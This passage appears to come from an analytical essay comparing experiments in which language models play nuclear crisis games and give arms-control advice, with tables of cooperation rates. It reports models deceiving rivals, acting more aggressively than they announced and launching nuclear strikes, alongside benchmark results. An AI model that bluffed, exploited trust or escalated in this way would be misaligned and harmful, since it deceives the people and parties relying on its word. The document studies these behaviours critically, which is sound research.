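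The models also deceived each other. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, which gave rivals reason to trust it. In mid-level moves, which ranged from a demonstration nuclear explosion to a limited nuclear strike, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and its rivals rated it much less credible.

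GPT-5.2 played more aggressively when games had a deadline. It was cautious and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but it won three quarters of its games when there was one. Its typical peak of escalation also rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening the rival's cities. In one game, it showed restraint for most of 18 turns, then ordered several battlefield nuclear strikes on the last turn, just after Gemini had predicted that it would keep to conventional weapons.

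But Payne paired the deadlines with particular stories. In one, defeat meant the overthrow of the leader's government, and in another the rival was about to launch a nuclear attack. None of the games without a deadline had stakes like these, so the stories may have caused some of the change.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, returning their forces to where they had started, made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the rules explain much of it. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory at the other's expense, so a model that made a concession would have lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much.

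The scoring was equivalent to setting k, the weight on a rival's gains in the relative-gains model, to 1, which makes cooperation impossible. The instructions also discouraged cooperation by telling leaders that they would lose their allies if they backed down, or that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. The games are therefore good evidence that these models can bluff and exploit trust, but poor evidence about whether they would accept a compromise that benefited both sides.

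Random accidents, which turned some actions into more extreme ones, also raised the level of violence. They occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Models launched three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 launched two of them, both because of accidents, and Gemini launched the third deliberately.

Even under these rules, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, although one was slowly losing territory. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh.

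### Advice on arms control

A government is more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it run a crisis. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and asked what the state in each should do. In the 25 arms-control scenarios, the only options were to cooperate or not. In one of these, a nuclear power is deciding whether to join a ban on nuclear tests. Environmental and public health activists want it to join, while officials in its weapons programme note that a ban could hold back technical advances. The researchers put every question to each model five times and shuffled the order of the options.

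| Model | Developer's country | Answers that recommended cooperation | Questions with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 4 | United States | 52% | 49% |
| Qwen3 | China | 48% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 47% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 46% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 31% | 86% |
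| GLM-4.7 | China | 28% | 77% |

The developer's country does not explain these differences. The most and least cooperative models are both Chinese, and two American models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, are nearly as far apart. Each country's four models average about 46 per cent. Jensen and colleagues do not group the models by country, because the groups would also differ in size, release date and safety training.

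The country that a model advised made more difference. On average, the models recommended cooperation in 40 per cent of their answers for the United States and 37 per cent for China, but in only 18 per cent for North Korea. This need not be bias, since states in different positions may reasonably be given different advice. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

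In the detailed results, seven of the eight models recommended cooperation less often to their developer's own country than to the other superpower. GLM recommended it in 8 per cent of its answers for China and 23 per cent of those for the United States. The exception was GPT-5.2, which treated the two almost equally. This pattern deserves a proper test, because Jensen and colleagues did not test it and some patterns will appear by chance among so many figures.

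The choice of advisers could matter a great deal when an agreement needs two willing governments. Suppose that each government asks one model once and follows its advice, and that the models' answers are independent. Both governments would cooperate about 26 per cent of the time if Washington used GPT-5.2 and Beijing used ERNIE, but about 1 per cent of the time if they used Gemini and GLM.

It is sensible to ask a model the same question more than once, because across all eight models only 65 per cent of the arms-control questions got the same answer all five times. Option order also affected some models. Llama picked the second option 65 per cent of the time even though the order was random, the rate expected if it answered three questions in ten by position alone. ERNIE and GPT-5.2 showed a weaker form of this bias, so their scores near 50 per cent may partly reflect the lack of a preference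 between the options. Gemini showed no such bias and was the most consistent model, but its refusals are not necessarily good advice.

Models that refuse arms control may only be refusing to cooperate without guarantees. In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both options and propose something else. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a state that relies on reciprocity should.

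All the arms-control questions also included a sentence about domestic officials' views. In the question about nuclear tests, this sentence was a warning that a ban might help rivals. The researchers never left such a sentence out, so its effect is unknown.

### Where the experiments agree and clash

Language models were more aggressive in both Chupilkin's and Payne's games when they knew at what point the game would end, which fits the theory of repeated games. Governments often set deadlines for talks and ultimatums, so an agent that has behaved well for months may behave differently on the last day.

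Across the experiments, models also responded strongly to what the rules rewarded. GPT-5.2 nearly always defected in *CoopEval*'s single-round games, but it achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain when the same games were repeated, and a larger share with mediators and contracts. This is encouraging for institutions because better rules changed the behaviour of self-interested models.

The results differ most on nuclear weapons. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 recommended using them in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. In Payne's crises, it used them in 64 per cent of its games. Those games gave it more opportunities, averaging about 16 turns, but at a rate of one in 10,000 per turn it would have used them in only about 0.2 per cent of games. The more likely explanation is that the benchmark asked for a single piece of advice, while in Payne's games the model was trying to win a long contest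 in which caution loses territory. Testing a model as an adviser therefore provides little evidence of how safe it would be as a commander.

How peaceful Claude appears also depends on the experiment. It was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's games and one of the most relentless in Payne's, although the two may have used different versions of it. Both agents in Chupilkin's games gained from continued peace, so an agent that expected restraint from its rival had a good reason to hold back, whereas in Payne's games it could exploit that restraint.

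The same difference may explain why communication was associated with fewer wars in one experiment and was used to deceive in the other. A promise is easier to believe when the speaker would also gain by keeping it. Two cyber-defence agents that share the goal of keeping a hospital's computers running might benefit from a way to talk, but they would have reason to lie if they were competing for control of the same network.

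### From role-play to real state systems

The model that a defence ministry deploys will have its own instructions, secret documents and limits on what it may do. Jensen and colleagues expect such a system to behave differently from the bare models they tested, and recommend evaluating each one separately. Instructions could make an agent more or less likely to escalate. A ministry might tell its agent to avoid war above all, which nobody told the agents in these games, or never to look weak.

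Familiar games may make models look better than they are. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. They suspect this is partly because the game is so common in the models' training text. In a dispute over whether a training run broke a treaty, models will not be given a table of payoffs.

Another gap is that the benchmark's questions were all in English, while a Chinese ministry would presumably use Chinese. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

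Small experiments also miss rare behaviour. Claude Sonnet played 20 basic games without a war, which is compatible with a true war rate as high as 14 per cent. Even a much larger test might not be enough for agents that meet constantly. An agent that attacked in one encounter out of 10,000 would probably pass a test of 1,000 encounters, yet it would start about a hundred fights in a million on real networks.

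None of these experiments included the people being advised, which is the largest gap in the research on AI advisers. A minister might ignore a model's advice to escalate, or might follow it because it was well written and arrived first. Jensen and colleagues report that Lamparth and colleagues found, in an earlier wargame between the United States and China, that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That finding does not show what people do after consulting a model.

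A better test would randomly assign officials to face the same crisis with or without an AI adviser. It would offer them a compromise that benefits both sides and give the adviser the instructions and language that a ministry would use. Until someone runs such a test, there is no direct evidence on whether AI advisers make states more or less cooperative. The evidence on agents that act for themselves is somewhat better. It shows that current models can cooperate when the rules reward it and can turn on each other when the rules do not, but how often they did so is specific to the games tested.
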